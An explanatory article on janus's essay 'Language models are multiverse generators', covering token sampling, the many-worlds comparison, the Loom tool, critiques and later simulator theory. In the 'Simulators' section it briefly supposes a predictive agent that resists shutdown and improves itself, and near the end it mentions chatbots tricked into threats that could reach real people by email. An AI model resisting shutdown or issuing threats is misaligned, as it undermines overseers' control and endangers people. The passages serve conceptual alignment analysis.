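# "Language models are multiverse generators": janus's essay and its comparison with many-worlds quantum mechanics

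## How a language model produces branching text, and how the essay came about

"Language models are multiverse generators" is an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in early 2021 on the blog generative.ink. It describes a language model as generating many possible continuations of a single prompt, each with its own probability. Janus compares these continuations to the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which one present also leads to many futures. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an early version of Fiora Starlight's introduction to a printed collection of janus's work, sums up the idea in roughly these terms.

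Judging the comparison takes some knowledge of both language models and many-worlds quantum mechanics. Language models are the easier place to start, because their branching involves little more than multiplication.

### Sampling, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that janus used, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It was autoregressive, meaning that it assigned a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), a workshop paper that sets out the same framework as the essay, describes the procedure for turning these probabilities into text as a loop.

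A program feeds the text so far (the context) into the model. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text as the new context until the program draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

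The draw is the only random step. Apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, the model computes the same probabilities every time it receives the same context, and ordinary software outside the model supplies the random number. But a single different draw changes the context for every later step. If someone runs the loop twice on one prompt, the two texts will usually diverge at some point, possibly at the first token, and each then continues from its own history. Most programs keep one result, but Reynolds and McDonell propose keeping several and continuing each of them, which yields a tree. Each possible continuation from a given point is a branch, and the whole tree that a model could produce from a prompt is the multiverse of that prompt.

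As a toy example, suppose the text so far is "The mentor was" and only three tokens can follow: "good" with probability 0.6, "evil" with 0.3 and "missing" with 0.1. The program samples a token by picking a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 gives "good", one from 0.6 up to 0.9 gives "evil", and the rest give "missing". Suppose also that the token after "evil" is either "and" or "but", with probability 0.5 each, and that the other two branches end after "good" and "missing".

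| Continuation of "The mentor was" | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| evil and | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| evil but | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| missing | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| All paths | | 1.00 |

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For a continuation of *n* tokens, in general:

P(token 1, …, token *n* | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token *n* | prompt, token 1, …, token *n* − 1)

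The probabilities of the paths add up to 1 however far the tree grows, because each split only divides the probability of the path that led to it. The 0.3 for "evil", for example, splits into two paths of 0.15 each.

Multiplication also makes any particular long text very improbable. A continuation of 100 tokens, each with a 50% chance at its step, has a probability of about 8 in 10^31. Any other text of the same kind is just as unlikely, and the model has to produce one of them, so the low probability doesn't mean the text is odd. The number of paths grows as fast as their probabilities shrink. With GPT-3's vocabulary, any prompt has about 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations and some 10^47 ten-token ones, nearly all of them gibberish with next to no probability. Reynolds and McDonell call the supply of futures "functionally infinite". The whole tree exists in the sense that the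 model assigns a definite probability to every path in it, but no computer ever stores it all, and a program that samples visits a few of the paths.

How widely the tree spreads depends partly on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and then rescaling so that the results sum to 1:

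new probability of a token = *p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all tokens)

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares the three probabilities in the example, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78 for "good", 0.20 for "evil" and 0.02 for "missing". "Good" goes from twice to four times as likely as "evil", and from six to 36 times as likely as "missing". The even split between "and" and "but" stays even, since squaring two equal numbers leaves them equal. A temperature of 2 brings the three probabilities closer together, to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

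Two independent runs at temperature 1 choose the same first token with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so they diverge at the first token 54% of the time. At temperature 0.5, they diverge there about 35% of the time. At temperatures close to zero, the program in practice always picks the most likely token, and the tree shrinks to a single line. The tree a user sees therefore depends on both the model and the sampling settings, and the same model can seem inventive or repetitive depending on the temperature the user chooses.

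### The many-worlds interpretation

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its state, and a state can combine several alternatives. An electron has a property called spin. If a physicist measures it along some direction the result is always either "up" or "down", never anything in between. Before the measurement, however, the electron can be in a superposition, a state containing both alternatives, each multiplied by a number called its amplitude:

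state = 0.8 × (up) + 0.6 × (down)

Under the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, the probability of observing a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. Here that is 0.64 for up and 0.36 for down.

Amplitudes are needed because, unlike probabilities, they can be negative (in general they are complex numbers) and so can cancel. Suppose a particle can reach the same spot by two routes, with amplitude 0.5 by one and −0.5 by the other. Either route alone would give a probability of 0.25, but with both open, the amplitudes add to zero and the particle never arrives there. Physicists call this interference, and it produces the dark bands that appear when light passes through two narrow slits.

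As long as nobody measures the system, its state changes smoothly and deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation. Many textbooks add a second rule, that measurement makes the superposition collapse at random to one of the alternatives, with probabilities given by the Born rule. This rule is awkward because measuring instruments consist of atoms, which presumably obey the Schrödinger equation like any others, and the textbook theory does not specify when an ordinary interaction becomes a measurement.

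In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed doing without collapse. He applied the Schrödinger equation to everything, including the instrument and the person reading it. When the observer measures the electron above, the combined state becomes:

0.8 × (up, and the observer has seen "up") + 0.6 × (down, and the observer has seen "down")

Both terms remain, and each contains an observer who sees one definite result and notices nothing unusual. The many-worlds, or Everettian, interpretation holds that both are equally real. Its core claim is that every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. As Reynolds and McDonell put it, observers do not collapse the uncertain world around them but "join it in ambiguity".

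Decoherence keeps observers from noticing the other branches. Two alternatives can interfere only while they differ in a few controllable respects. Once an instrument has registered a result, the difference spreads almost at once to air molecules, stray light and the observer's brain. Bringing the branches back together would mean undoing all of those changes exactly, which is impossible in practice, so each branch evolves as if the others did not exist.

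Everett's proposal has a well-known difficulty with probability. If both outcomes certainly happen, it is unclear what it means to call one of them 64% likely, and counting the two branches would suggest 50%. David Deutsch and David Wallace have tried to derive the Born rule from principles of rational choice for a person about to branch. Critics reply that the derivations assume something close to what they are meant to prove. Reynolds and McDonell do not discuss this dispute. They describe many-worlds as increasingly popular among quantum physicists. It is still one of several interpretations, and no experiment has yet singled it out from the rest. Their sketch covers decoherence and measurement without collapse. It mentions probabilities but not amplitudes or the Born rule, which affects how far the comparison with text can go.

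### Janus, GPT-3 and the publication of the essay

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. The essayist Gwern wrote in *GPT-3* that it was 116 times the size of the largest version of its predecessor, GPT-2, and found that it could pick up new patterns and tasks from a user's text alone. It was a base model, trained only to predict text and not trained further to act as an assistant. Making requests therefore achieved little, so users wrote the opening of a document and let the model continue it. The continuation could go almost anywhere.

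Janus came across it that summer. According to Starlight's *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* (2025), janus had until then been an amateur researcher in optics, creating interference patterns with light and re-deriving the mathematics behind them. If so, janus was already familiar with wave physics by then. Starlight learned this while living in janus's shared house in the summer of 2023, so the account is second-hand, though fairly close to the source.

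Over the following months janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, at first through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and the model narrates what happens next. Later OpenAI gave janus access to the API, which lets a programmer's own software call the model directly. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* notes that AI Dungeon and the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out the model, supported only one continuation at a time from a given prompt. Users could regenerate a passage to get alternatives, but they couldn't see them side by side. janus used the API to build Loom, a writing tool that makes this possible and stores the continuations as a tree. Starlight credits the multiverse idea with helping to inspire Loom.

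The essay followed in early 2021. It is the first of eleven pieces in Starlight's chronological collection, before janus's work on prompting and before *Simulators*, the 2022 essay that made janus widely known among AI alignment researchers. In the preface, Starlight ranks the multiverse generator and the simulator as probably the two most important concepts janus developed.

Reynolds and McDonell's paper dates from the same few months. It appeared as a preprint in February 2021, and they presented it on 13 April at HAI-GEN's *2nd Workshop on Human-AI Co-Creation with Generative Models* (2021), part of that year's ACM conference on intelligent user interfaces. Submissions were due by 15 January. HAI-GEN's *Keynote speakers, papers, and demos* (2021) lists the paper first in the day's last session, which was on tools for producing text. The organisers announced the published proceedings on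 9 July.

The second section of the paper has the essay's title as its heading. It explains sampling and then draws an "analogy to Everettian quantum physics". Both texts also present a tool for writing with a branching model. The paper's tool is an unnamed interface built on GPT-3, and the name Loom never appears. The paper gives far more space to the design of this tool than to physics, which reflects its audience of interface researchers. The organisers had asked how to build systems that make people feel they have "creative superpowers", and Reynolds and McDonell use the same phrase for what a good interface should offer.

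Janus did not post the essay on LessWrong, the discussion forum where *Simulators* later found many of its readers. A forum member eventually recommended it there in *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, and wondered why janus had never posted it. The member described the essay as an analogy and a "playful metaphysical frame" in which language models resemble the laws that drive an Everettian multiverse. The post introduces janus as the author of *Simulators* and calls Loom well established, so it came at least a year and a half after the essay. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide to working with base models, similarly presents the comparison as an "intuition pump" that janus suggested for thinking about what happens when a user generates text with GPT.

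## The essay's argument, and how far the quantum comparison holds

### From repeated sampling to simulated worlds

The argument begins with the tree of continuations that repeated sampling produces. Reynolds and McDonell call this tree a multiverse, which at this stage is only a name for a data structure.

They then point out the resemblance to Everett's physics. The text so far corresponds to the present state of the world, the model (as in the essay) to the law that governs how that state changes, and the continuations to the branches. In cosmology, "multiverse" has a different meaning. Quanta Magazine notes that it refers there to universes born in separate Big Bangs that never had physical contact. Everett's branches do share a past, just as continuations of the same prompt share that prompt.

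This resemblance doesn't explain why a tree of sentences should count as a tree of worlds, so Reynolds and McDonell turn to David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing and is one of the best-known defenders of many-worlds. Deutsch imagined a universal virtual reality generator, which could simulate every environment that physics allows. A flight simulator does this for a single environment. It stores the state of the aircraft, applies the rules of flight to that state and the pilot's latest movement, and displays the result. The universal generator would also apply a rule to a state to get the next one, which is how physicists describe the evolution of the actual world. On this view, anything that evolves a state accurately is simulating a world.

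A language model also applies a rule to a state, except that the state is a description in words. If the prompt describes a glass sliding off a table, the glass will break in most continuations and somebody will catch it in a few. Reynolds and McDonell see this as a rough beginning of Deutsch's machine. They concede that language models "fall well short" of it. Part of the shortfall is a difference in kind, because Deutsch's generator must get the physics right, while a base model learns to continue text the way people would write it. In a fairy tale, the right continuation may be that the glass grows wings.

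Deutsch's idea also doesn't depend on branching, since a universal generator could render a deterministic solar system with only one future. In the argument about language models, sampling produces the tree and simulation produces the worlds, so an objection to one claim may not apply to the other.

### One story, two kinds of multiplicity

Reynolds and McDonell use questions about a story to separate two kinds of multiplicity. For example, a prompt might describe a hero in a locked cell whose mentor, the only person who knew where she was hiding, is walking down the corridor with the key. The prompt leaves open whether she will escape and whether the mentor is good or evil.

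Dynamic multiplicity means that many futures can follow from the same situation. The hero may escape, or the guard may wake up, or the key may break in the lock. Interpretational multiplicity concerns the present, when the text so far fits more than one situation. For example, the mentor in the corridor could be a rescuer or a traitor.

To see how the two combine, suppose that 70% of the weight falls on continuations with a good mentor and 30% on those with an evil one, and that the hero escapes 80% of the time if the mentor is good and 20% if the mentor is evil.

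| Mentor | Hero | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | escapes | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| good | stays locked up | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.14 |
| evil | escapes | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| evil | stays locked up | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |

Her overall chance of escape is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Learning whether she escapes also changes the probability that the mentor was good. If she escapes, it rises from 0.70 to 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.90. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.37.

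The model's output doesn't distinguish the two kinds, because at each step it is a single list of token probabilities. A 62% chance of escape could come from doubt about the mentor's loyalty, or equally from a mentor known to be good and an unreliable lock. The difference appears over longer stretches of text. If the mentor's loyalty is open, the continuations fall into two groups, and within each group the mentor's tone of voice, the use of the key and the ending tend to go together. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* connects branching with this kind of missing information, noting that the context usually contains too little to identify the process that produced it.

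Reynolds and McDonell claim that people already reason over such trees. They describe human imagination as a multiverse generator and treat reading and writing as multiversal acts. A reader halfway through the prison story has several endings and at least two versions of the mentor in mind, and rules some of them out with each page. The writer has to manage the same possibilities. Suspense requires that the reader not know whether the door will open, and the twist that the mentor is evil works only if it is compatible with every earlier page. The claim is plausible and explains why a branching tool might suit novelists, but it rests on examples rather than experiments. Readers presumably consider only a handful of possibilities and don't assign them exact probabilities as a model does.

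### What carries over from physics

The comparison is strongest where it describes one rule with many weighted outcomes. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, writes in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* that Everett's many-worlds picture is the closest to a straightforward picture of the equations. It has one law and no extra step for measurement. A language model is likewise a single function that covers the entire tree of possible continuations of any prompt.

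The weights also follow the same arithmetic. If an electron measurement gives "up" with probability 0.64, a further fifty-fifty measurement splits that branch into two with weights of 0.32 each, just as a path with probability 0.3 can split into two of 0.15 at the next token. Mathematicians call weights that behave this way a measure. The weights have a clearer meaning in text, because the program draws only one continuation, and a weight of 0.3 is the chance that it draws that one. Everettians still have to explain what probability means when every outcome happens.

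Branches also develop separately in both cases. A program that extends the story of the evil mentor uses only that story's text, not the other continuations. Decohered branches of the world are similarly independent, but they become so through countless physical interactions, whereas two texts are independent from the first token on which they differ. A user can undo this independence by copying a sentence from one continuation into another, but Everett's multiverse has nobody outside it who could do the same.

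Janus later suggested another similarity while discussing *Language Ex Machina*, a LessWrong post that janus had assembled from model output. On this view, each measurement adds "gratuitous bits of specification" to our branch of the world, much as each random draw does to a text. Singling out one path of probability *p* through the tree of possible texts takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A path with probability 0.15 takes about 2.7 bits, and a path of a hundred tokens with probability 50% each takes 100 bits. Specifying the whole tree takes no further bits once the model and the prompt are given. An Everettian can likewise say that the physical law and the starting state fix all the branches of the universe, and that only an observer inside a branch has to add which results occurred there.

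### Interference, ambiguity and the branches nobody computes

Quantum interference has no counterpart in language models. If a particle can reach a point by two routes with amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2, the amplitudes cancel and the particle never arrives there. If the routes were classical, with probability 1/4 each, it would arrive half the time.

Text follows the classical rule that the probabilities of separate routes to the same outcome add. A language model can sometimes produce one word in several ways, say as the single token "missing" or as "miss" followed by "ing". If each route had probability 1/4, the word would appear with probability 1/2. In the same way, every path on which the hero escapes adds to her chance of escaping, and none subtracts from it. Negative numbers inside the network can cancel positive ones while the model computes a token's score, but this happens within a single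 step, never between two branches.

Reynolds and McDonell write that other branches decohere, but they never mention interference, the phenomenon that decoherence suppresses. Their comparison can be defended on the grounds that people only ever live in decohered branches, which do look like a tree with ordinary probabilities. But the possible results of rolling a die repeatedly also form such a tree, so the resemblance that remains is not specifically quantum.

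When the text hasn't settled whether the mentor is good or evil, the ambiguity is ordinary uncertainty rather than a quantum superposition. An electron can show the difference. Suppose it has equal amplitudes for up and down, each 1/√2 or about 0.71. A vertical measurement gives "up" half the time, as it would if someone had tossed a coin and prepared the electron as up or down accordingly. A sideways measurement separates the two cases, because the superposed electron comes out "right" every time and the coin-toss electron does so only half the time. No question about the mentor can serve as that sideways measurement, since every prediction is an average over the good mentor and the evil one, like the 0.62 above.

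Text branches can also have different pasts, whereas Everettian branches that split at noon share the same morning. Two continuations of the prison story share the same prompt, yet in one the mentor betrayed the hero weeks ago and in the other the mentor never did. Reynolds and McDonell partly allow for this by distinguishing interpretational multiplicity from the many futures of a single state, but they do not offer a physical counterpart for this multiplicity.

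The model also never computes most of the tree. Once the program draws a token, the model does no further work on continuations of the tokens that weren't chosen. With GPT-3, computing the probabilities of every two-token continuation of a prompt would take 50,258 runs of the model, and doing so for every three-token continuation would take about 2.5 billion. In many-worlds, by contrast, the branches an observer doesn't see are as real as the one they see.

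*Exploring the multiverse of large language models*, an introductory post, describes the model as creating the multiverse and the decoding strategy (the rule for choosing tokens) as selecting a world from it. Everett's theory has no selecting step, so a program that draws one continuation and discards the rest looks more like wavefunction collapse in textbook quantum mechanics. It becomes more like many-worlds as the user keeps more branches. Reynolds and McDonell do not discuss how few of the possible futures any computer computes.

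Samplers usually imitate randomness with a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. Apart from rounding differences, the same seed, prompt and settings always produce the same text. Many-worlds is also deterministic, and under it all uncertainty is due to missing information, as the LessWrong post *Aleatoric uncertainty is a skill issue* points out. But the Schrödinger equation determines that every branch occurs, whereas a seed determines which single branch the user gets. Reynolds and McDonell write that sampling "can be" stochastic, which allows for a fixed seed, though they don't discuss one. They also describe the quantum future as indeterminate, which fits the collapse view better than Everett's.

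### Chess engines, literary worlds and ordinary chance

The LessWrong user alexrjl found the essay's framing natural and got useful ideas from it, but worried that it was compelling mostly because people are so good at reading meaning into text. Many other processes branch, so one could replace the language model with Stockfish, a chess engine, AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, or PioSolver, which computes poker strategies. In alexrjl's view, "Stockfish is a multiverse generator" would be basically the same essay, only less beautiful. Each program has options at every step and a score for each option, and softmax can turn those scores into probabilities. Alexrjl noted that chess positions can repeat, so paths can rejoin and the structure is not strictly a tree, but was unsure how much this mattered.

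The objection succeeds against the tree taken alone, because branching and softmax do not set language models apart from chess engines or tie either of them to quantum mechanics. A reply has to come from Deutsch's half of the argument. Every path through Stockfish's tree is a game of chess, while the paths through a language model's tree can describe a chess game, the players' quarrel afterwards or a prison break. A chess engine's score also differs in meaning from a base model's probability, since the score measures how good a move is and the probability measures how likely the text is to continue in a certain way, which makes it a forecast of what happens next in the story.

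Poker is the hardest of alexrjl's examples to answer. In Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards knows that a single opponent could hold any of 1,225 hands, so the game has many possible presents as well as many possible futures. But the deal has already fixed the opponent's hand, whereas the mentor's loyalty is still undecided and the text can go on to make the mentor loyal or disloyal.

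Other critics accept the branching but question the use of physics to describe it. The linguist Jiří Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argues that literary theory, which has discussed possible worlds for decades, suits the subject better because a language model represents the narrative world and only indirectly the physical one. Each new token could count as what the theory calls a relation of accessibility, the link between a world and the others that are possible from its standpoint. Milička attributes the popularity of the many-worlds comparison to AI specialists knowing more about physics than about narratology, the study of how stories work.

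This proposal handles the mentor well. Literary theorists often regard fictional worlds as incomplete. Shakespeare never settles how many children Lady Macbeth had, so on this view there is no fact about the number. An undecided mentor is the same kind of gap and needs no superposition. In its usual form, however, the theory lacks numerical weights. Accessibility is normally a yes-or-no relation, and a language model gives nearly every token some probability above zero, so on a strict reading almost any world, including gibberish, would be accessible from any prompt. Physics supplies weights and a rule for how a state changes over time, but so does ordinary probability theory, so Milička is right that Everett's interpretation isn't needed for them. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since the same paper builds on janus's later theory of models as simulators.

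OpenAI's model code-davinci-002 wrote nearly all of the post *Language Ex Machina*, with janus choosing among its continuations and making small edits. The post calls the way a model produces text "completely analogous" to nature under quantum mechanics, and it credits creativity and jokes to the quantum nature of language. One reader objected to the physics, having found everything solid until the post "started mixing up quantum vs classical uncertainty".

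The reader is right about the physics, as the sideways measurement shows. The complaint is about a later and wilder text than the 2021 essay, but it would also apply to anyone who took the essay to mean that unsettled words are literally in superposition. Janus had attached a warning to *Language Ex Machina* that not everything in it was technically correct and that some statements make sense only as poetry does. The warning excuses the wording, but the claim is still wrong.

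A better reply is that the mixing does no harm for many purposes. Someone waiting for a measurement result, or for the next word, can bet on the same odds whether they come from squared amplitudes or from ignorance. The mixing does harm when a writer concludes that language needs quantum mechanics to be surprising. Another reader of the post argued against that conclusion by imagining a GPT that takes its random numbers from a deterministic generator. The reader argued that small differences at the start would still lead to very different texts, and that valuable complexity would not require true randomness. A reply in the thread agreed.

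## From the essay to Loom and simulator theory, 2021 to 2025

### Which came first, Loom or the multiverse

Reynolds and McDonell's paper is the best evidence on how the tool began because they wrote it while the interface was still new. They write that the interface grew out of using GPT-3 for ordinary linear writing, and that they had worked on prototypes over the "past several months". The paper appeared in February 2021, so the first prototypes probably date from the second half of 2020, before janus published the essay.

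The paper's unnamed interface is very likely Loom or an early version of it, since both have one view for exploring a tree of text and another for reading it. In *loom*, the tool's GitHub repository, socketteer describes Loom as a "multiversal tree writing interface", and the paper's abstract has almost the same phrase.

The forum member who later posted *Link to Language models are multiverse generators* understood that the analogy had partly inspired Loom, and Starlight agrees. Starlight also writes, in *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, that janus formed theories about GPT-3 while exploring it with Loom, so in that account Loom also influenced janus's ideas.

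These versions are compatible. Anyone who writes with GPT-3 one continuation at a time soon loses a good passage by regenerating it, which is reason enough to store the alternatives in a tree. The comparison with many-worlds could then have shaped how the tool developed, for instance by encouraging its makers to treat every branch as worth visiting rather than as a rejected draft. The published essay can't have prompted the tool, because janus introduces Loom in it.

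### Writing in a tree

In Loom, each passage of text is a node. The user picks a node and asks for several continuations, and each one becomes a child of that node. The tree view shows the nodes as a diagram with collapsible branches, while read mode shows the path from the opening to the current node as a continuous story. Users can move a branch to a different parent, combine two trees, or save an edit as a new sibling to keep the original wording. They can also select a token and step through its "counterfactual" alternatives, the other tokens the model might have produced there.

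Reynolds and McDonell also let a node have several parents, and even let paths loop back on themselves. If the hero of the prison story can escape through the sewer or by bribing a guard, both routes may lead to the same scene at the harbour, and the writer needs only one copy of it. The tool allows this because writers find it convenient, but it matches neither language models nor many-worlds quantum mechanics. A model computes its probabilities from all the text so far, so the likely continuations of the harbour scene depend on the route taken to it. Decohered branches of the physical world don't rejoin, for practical purposes.

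Most of Loom shows text that the model has already generated, but a display called the block multiverse shows the probabilities of what could come next. The "Wavefunction" button opens the display, and the "Propagate" button plots the possible next tokens as blocks. A set of online notes, also titled *loom*, describes the display as a plot of the probabilities of the paths the text could take over the next few tokens. For the toy prompt "The mentor was", "good" would fill 60% of the space, "evil" 30% and "missing" 10%.

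Clicking on "evil" zooms in on that block, which socketteer calls renormalizing. The display now shows only that path, which has probability 0.3, so "and" and "but" each grow from 0.15 of the old display to 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5 of the new one. A physicist who has just read "up" on an instrument makes the same adjustment, setting the probability of "up" to 1 and calculating later probabilities relative to it. The user can also type in the real continuation of a text, and Loom colours the blocks for that continuation black. A thin black block means the model gave a low probability to what the author wrote.

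There is little evidence that any of this helps writers. Reynolds and McDonell had five beta users, three of whom reported new creative freedom. If one of those three had answered differently, most of the users would not have reported it. GPT-3 was also a novelty in early 2021, and we can't tell from the reports how much of the effect came from the tree and how much from the model. A better test would give the same writers the same model twice, once with a tree interface and once with a linear one.

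Reynolds and McDonell also report that writers could feel less ownership of the text. This is plausible, since the tool lets someone produce a long story mostly by choosing between completions. One person on LessWrong said that seeing several completions at once made it easier not to be hurt by what GPT wrote.

Other programmers have built tools with the same design. *weave multiversal writing tool* (mdegans, 2024) is a small tree-writing program "akin to" Loom that works with several language-model engines. Loom itself no longer depends on GPT-3, and socketteer now explains how to run it with open models such as Meta's Llama 3 on the user's own computer.

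### What "Simulators" kept and added

Janus recalled that using Loom to generate the branches of *Language Ex Machina* had also helped form many of the ideas in the series of posts that began with *Simulators* in September 2022.

Another text that janus made with Loom, *HPMOR 32.5*, illustrates the theory. Its characters start to wonder whether an incoherent AI is simulating them, and as Starlight notes, they are right. On janus's account, the characters are the ones wondering, and the model only supplies the rule that determines what happens to them next.

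*Simulators* keeps the 2021 essay's idea that a language model carries a text forward in time as a law of physics carries the world forward, but janus now says much less about many-worlds. *Simulators* also introduces the terms "simulator" for the model and "simulacra" for the things the model produces. A simulacrum is usually a character, but it can also be a crowd or a thunderstorm.

Janus compares the two to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each alive or dead. One fixed rule determines whether a square will be alive at the next step, based on its present state and its eight neighbours. Under this rule, a pattern of five live squares called the glider travels diagonally across the grid, though the rule itself has no location or direction.

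The distinction matters when people test a model. A failed exam shows the limits of the student's knowledge, not of the laws of physics that govern the student. Janus thinks people miss this difference with GPT-3 when they try one prompt, get a wrong answer and conclude that the model doesn't know the right one. A different prompt may produce a simulacrum that does. For example, GPT-3 sorted lists much better when the prompt looked like Python code, and janus puts the gain in accuracy at 400%.

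Much of the essay argues that the model is not an agent, meaning something that chooses its actions to achieve a goal. Earlier thinking about AI alignment had mostly assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent. janus reasons that if GPT were an agent whose goal was accurate prediction, we would expect it to steer its text toward predictable passages, try to improve itself and resist shutdown. Training does not reward this behavior. The model predicts each token of an existing text, and the score for that prediction determines how the network is adjusted. During training it never continues a text on its own, so the score never depends on the later effects of anything it wrote.

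The scoring also explains why a base model spreads its probability over many branches. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that in the training text "The mentor was" continues with "good" 60% of the time, "evil" 30% and "missing" 10%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average penalty of 1.30 bits, the lowest possible. A more confident model, with 0.9 on "good" and 0.05 on each of the others, averages 1.82 bits, because its penalty is large in the 40% of cases where "good" is wrong. An agent trying to be right as often as possible would instead answer "good" every time.

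Janus concludes that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the model's own limit. In a scene with a villain and a detective, the model will let the villain lose as readily as win. This holds only if training produces a network that predicts and has no other aims, which janus leaves as an open question.

The physics vocabulary changed. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes GPT as a "time evolution operator", the physics term for what turns a state at one moment into the state at a later one. *Production of simulacra*, a set of notes on the theory, calls drawing a token a random "measurement" and settling on a single token "wavefunction collapse". These terms come from textbook quantum mechanics rather than many-worlds, and they suit ordinary sampling better.

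### Semiotic physics

In January 2023 a group that had held a seminar series on simulator theory tried to express the comparison mathematically. They called the result semiotic physics, a physics of signs. It treats the model as a transition rule and a text as a trajectory, and uses concepts from dynamical systems theory to describe how texts develop. An attractor, for example, is a text that continues in much the same way despite small changes to its opening.

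As an example, they had OpenAI's ada model generate sequences of coin flips, allowing it only the tokens 0 and 1. The sequences ended in 0 much more often than in 1, and once the model had produced the same token four or five times in a row, it tended to keep producing it. With a fair coin, any particular sequence of 20 flips has a probability of about one in a million. If a model is fair for the first five flips but, after five zeros, gives each further zero a probability of 0.95, the probability of 20 zeros is about 1.4%, so a single branch can hold a noticeable share of the tree's total probability.

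The theorems fared worse. According to one, the probability of a text shrinks to zero as the text gets longer. Readers pointed out that infinitely many factors below 1 can have a product above zero. For example, the product ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, in which each factor is 1 − 1/*n*², approaches ½. The group then added the condition that, with few exceptions, no token's probability may exceed a fixed limit below 1, and conceded that a model stuck in a loop might violate this condition.

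Another theorem is still wrong after revision. It implies that in long texts the total probability of getting from one token to another shrinks at the same rate as the probability of the likeliest single path between them. A fair coin is a counterexample. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, 512 end in heads. Each has a probability of 1/1,024, which halves with every added flip, but the total probability of ending in heads stays at ½. Likewise, the hero's escape in the prison story can be likely even though any exact wording of it is extremely unlikely.

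Commenters also disagreed with the group about what counts as the state of the simulated world. One imagined a story about a princess whose dress the text never describes. The colour stays open until somebody asks about it, so the text is at best a partial view of the situation. This is the interpretational multiplicity described in the 2021 paper. The Schrödinger equation acts on the full physical state. The group itself noted that the equation contains no information about the particular things it governs, whereas a model given a politician's name has to draw most of the relevant information about that person from its own network.

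### Role-play and the game of 20 questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds brought janus's multiverse idea into academic work on chatbots. They captioned a diagram of a branching conversation with the title of janus's essay, and cited janus for the concept of simulacra.

They wanted a way to talk about chatbots that doesn't treat them as people. They suggest that a chatbot plays a role, but more like an improviser whose part takes shape during the performance than an actor with a script. More strictly, they describe it as maintaining a "superposition of simulacra" rather than playing a single character, and they define this as a probability distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far. Defined this way, "superposition" has no quantum content, so the objection that it confuses quantum with classical uncertainty doesn't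 apply.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot has answered that its object is alive, smaller than a cat and able to swim. The user gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot says a frog. The user then regenerates the reply, and the chatbot says a goldfish. Both fit all the earlier answers, but a person who had thought of a frog at the start would say "frog" every time. They conclude that the chatbot never chose an object, and that each answer only narrowed the possible objects.

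Shanahan and colleagues give no figures for how often the object changes. A change is strong evidence that the chatbot hadn't settled on an object, but the absence of a change is only weak evidence that it had, because the earlier answers may leave only one candidate, or the temperature may be so low that the chatbot always picks the most likely token. They also point out that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in a monologue hidden from the user.

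They agree with janus that the simulator has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense". A user who tricks a chatbot into making threats has therefore brought out another character, not the model's true self. They admit that this distinction matters less when the chatbot can send email, because a simulated character's threat can then reach a real person.

Two years later, Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, used the branching conversation to ask what a chatbot's "I" could refer to. It might be the trained model, the process running in a data centre or a single conversation. But a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue it differently without destroying the first version. If the user mentions a divorce in only one branch, the two histories have an equal claim to be the same "I", and each holds a range of possible characters.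 Shanahan finds that no candidate for a lasting self survives close examination, and compares this to the Buddhist idea of emptiness. He uses the multiverse as an image and openly seeks poetic rather than literal truth.

### Does calling a model a simulator predict anything?

*Simulators* reached readers well beyond alignment research, and Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) covered it in a January episode. It also drew the objection on LessWrong that calling a model a "simulator" does little to predict what it will do.

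One critic argued that almost anything that works in steps would qualify as a simulator. AlphaZero explores many branches of possible games move by move, but calling it a simulator doesn't help anyone predict its next move. If "simulator" instead means a network that internally re-enacts the process that produced the text, the critic thought language models probably aren't simulators.

The critic's example was a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. Some documents give the hash first and the original text afterwards. The writer of such a document already had the text, so re-enacting the writer's steps does not help a model that sees the hash first. The critic had also met readers who inferred from *Simulators* that language models could never outdo people because they only simulate people, an inference that events have refuted.

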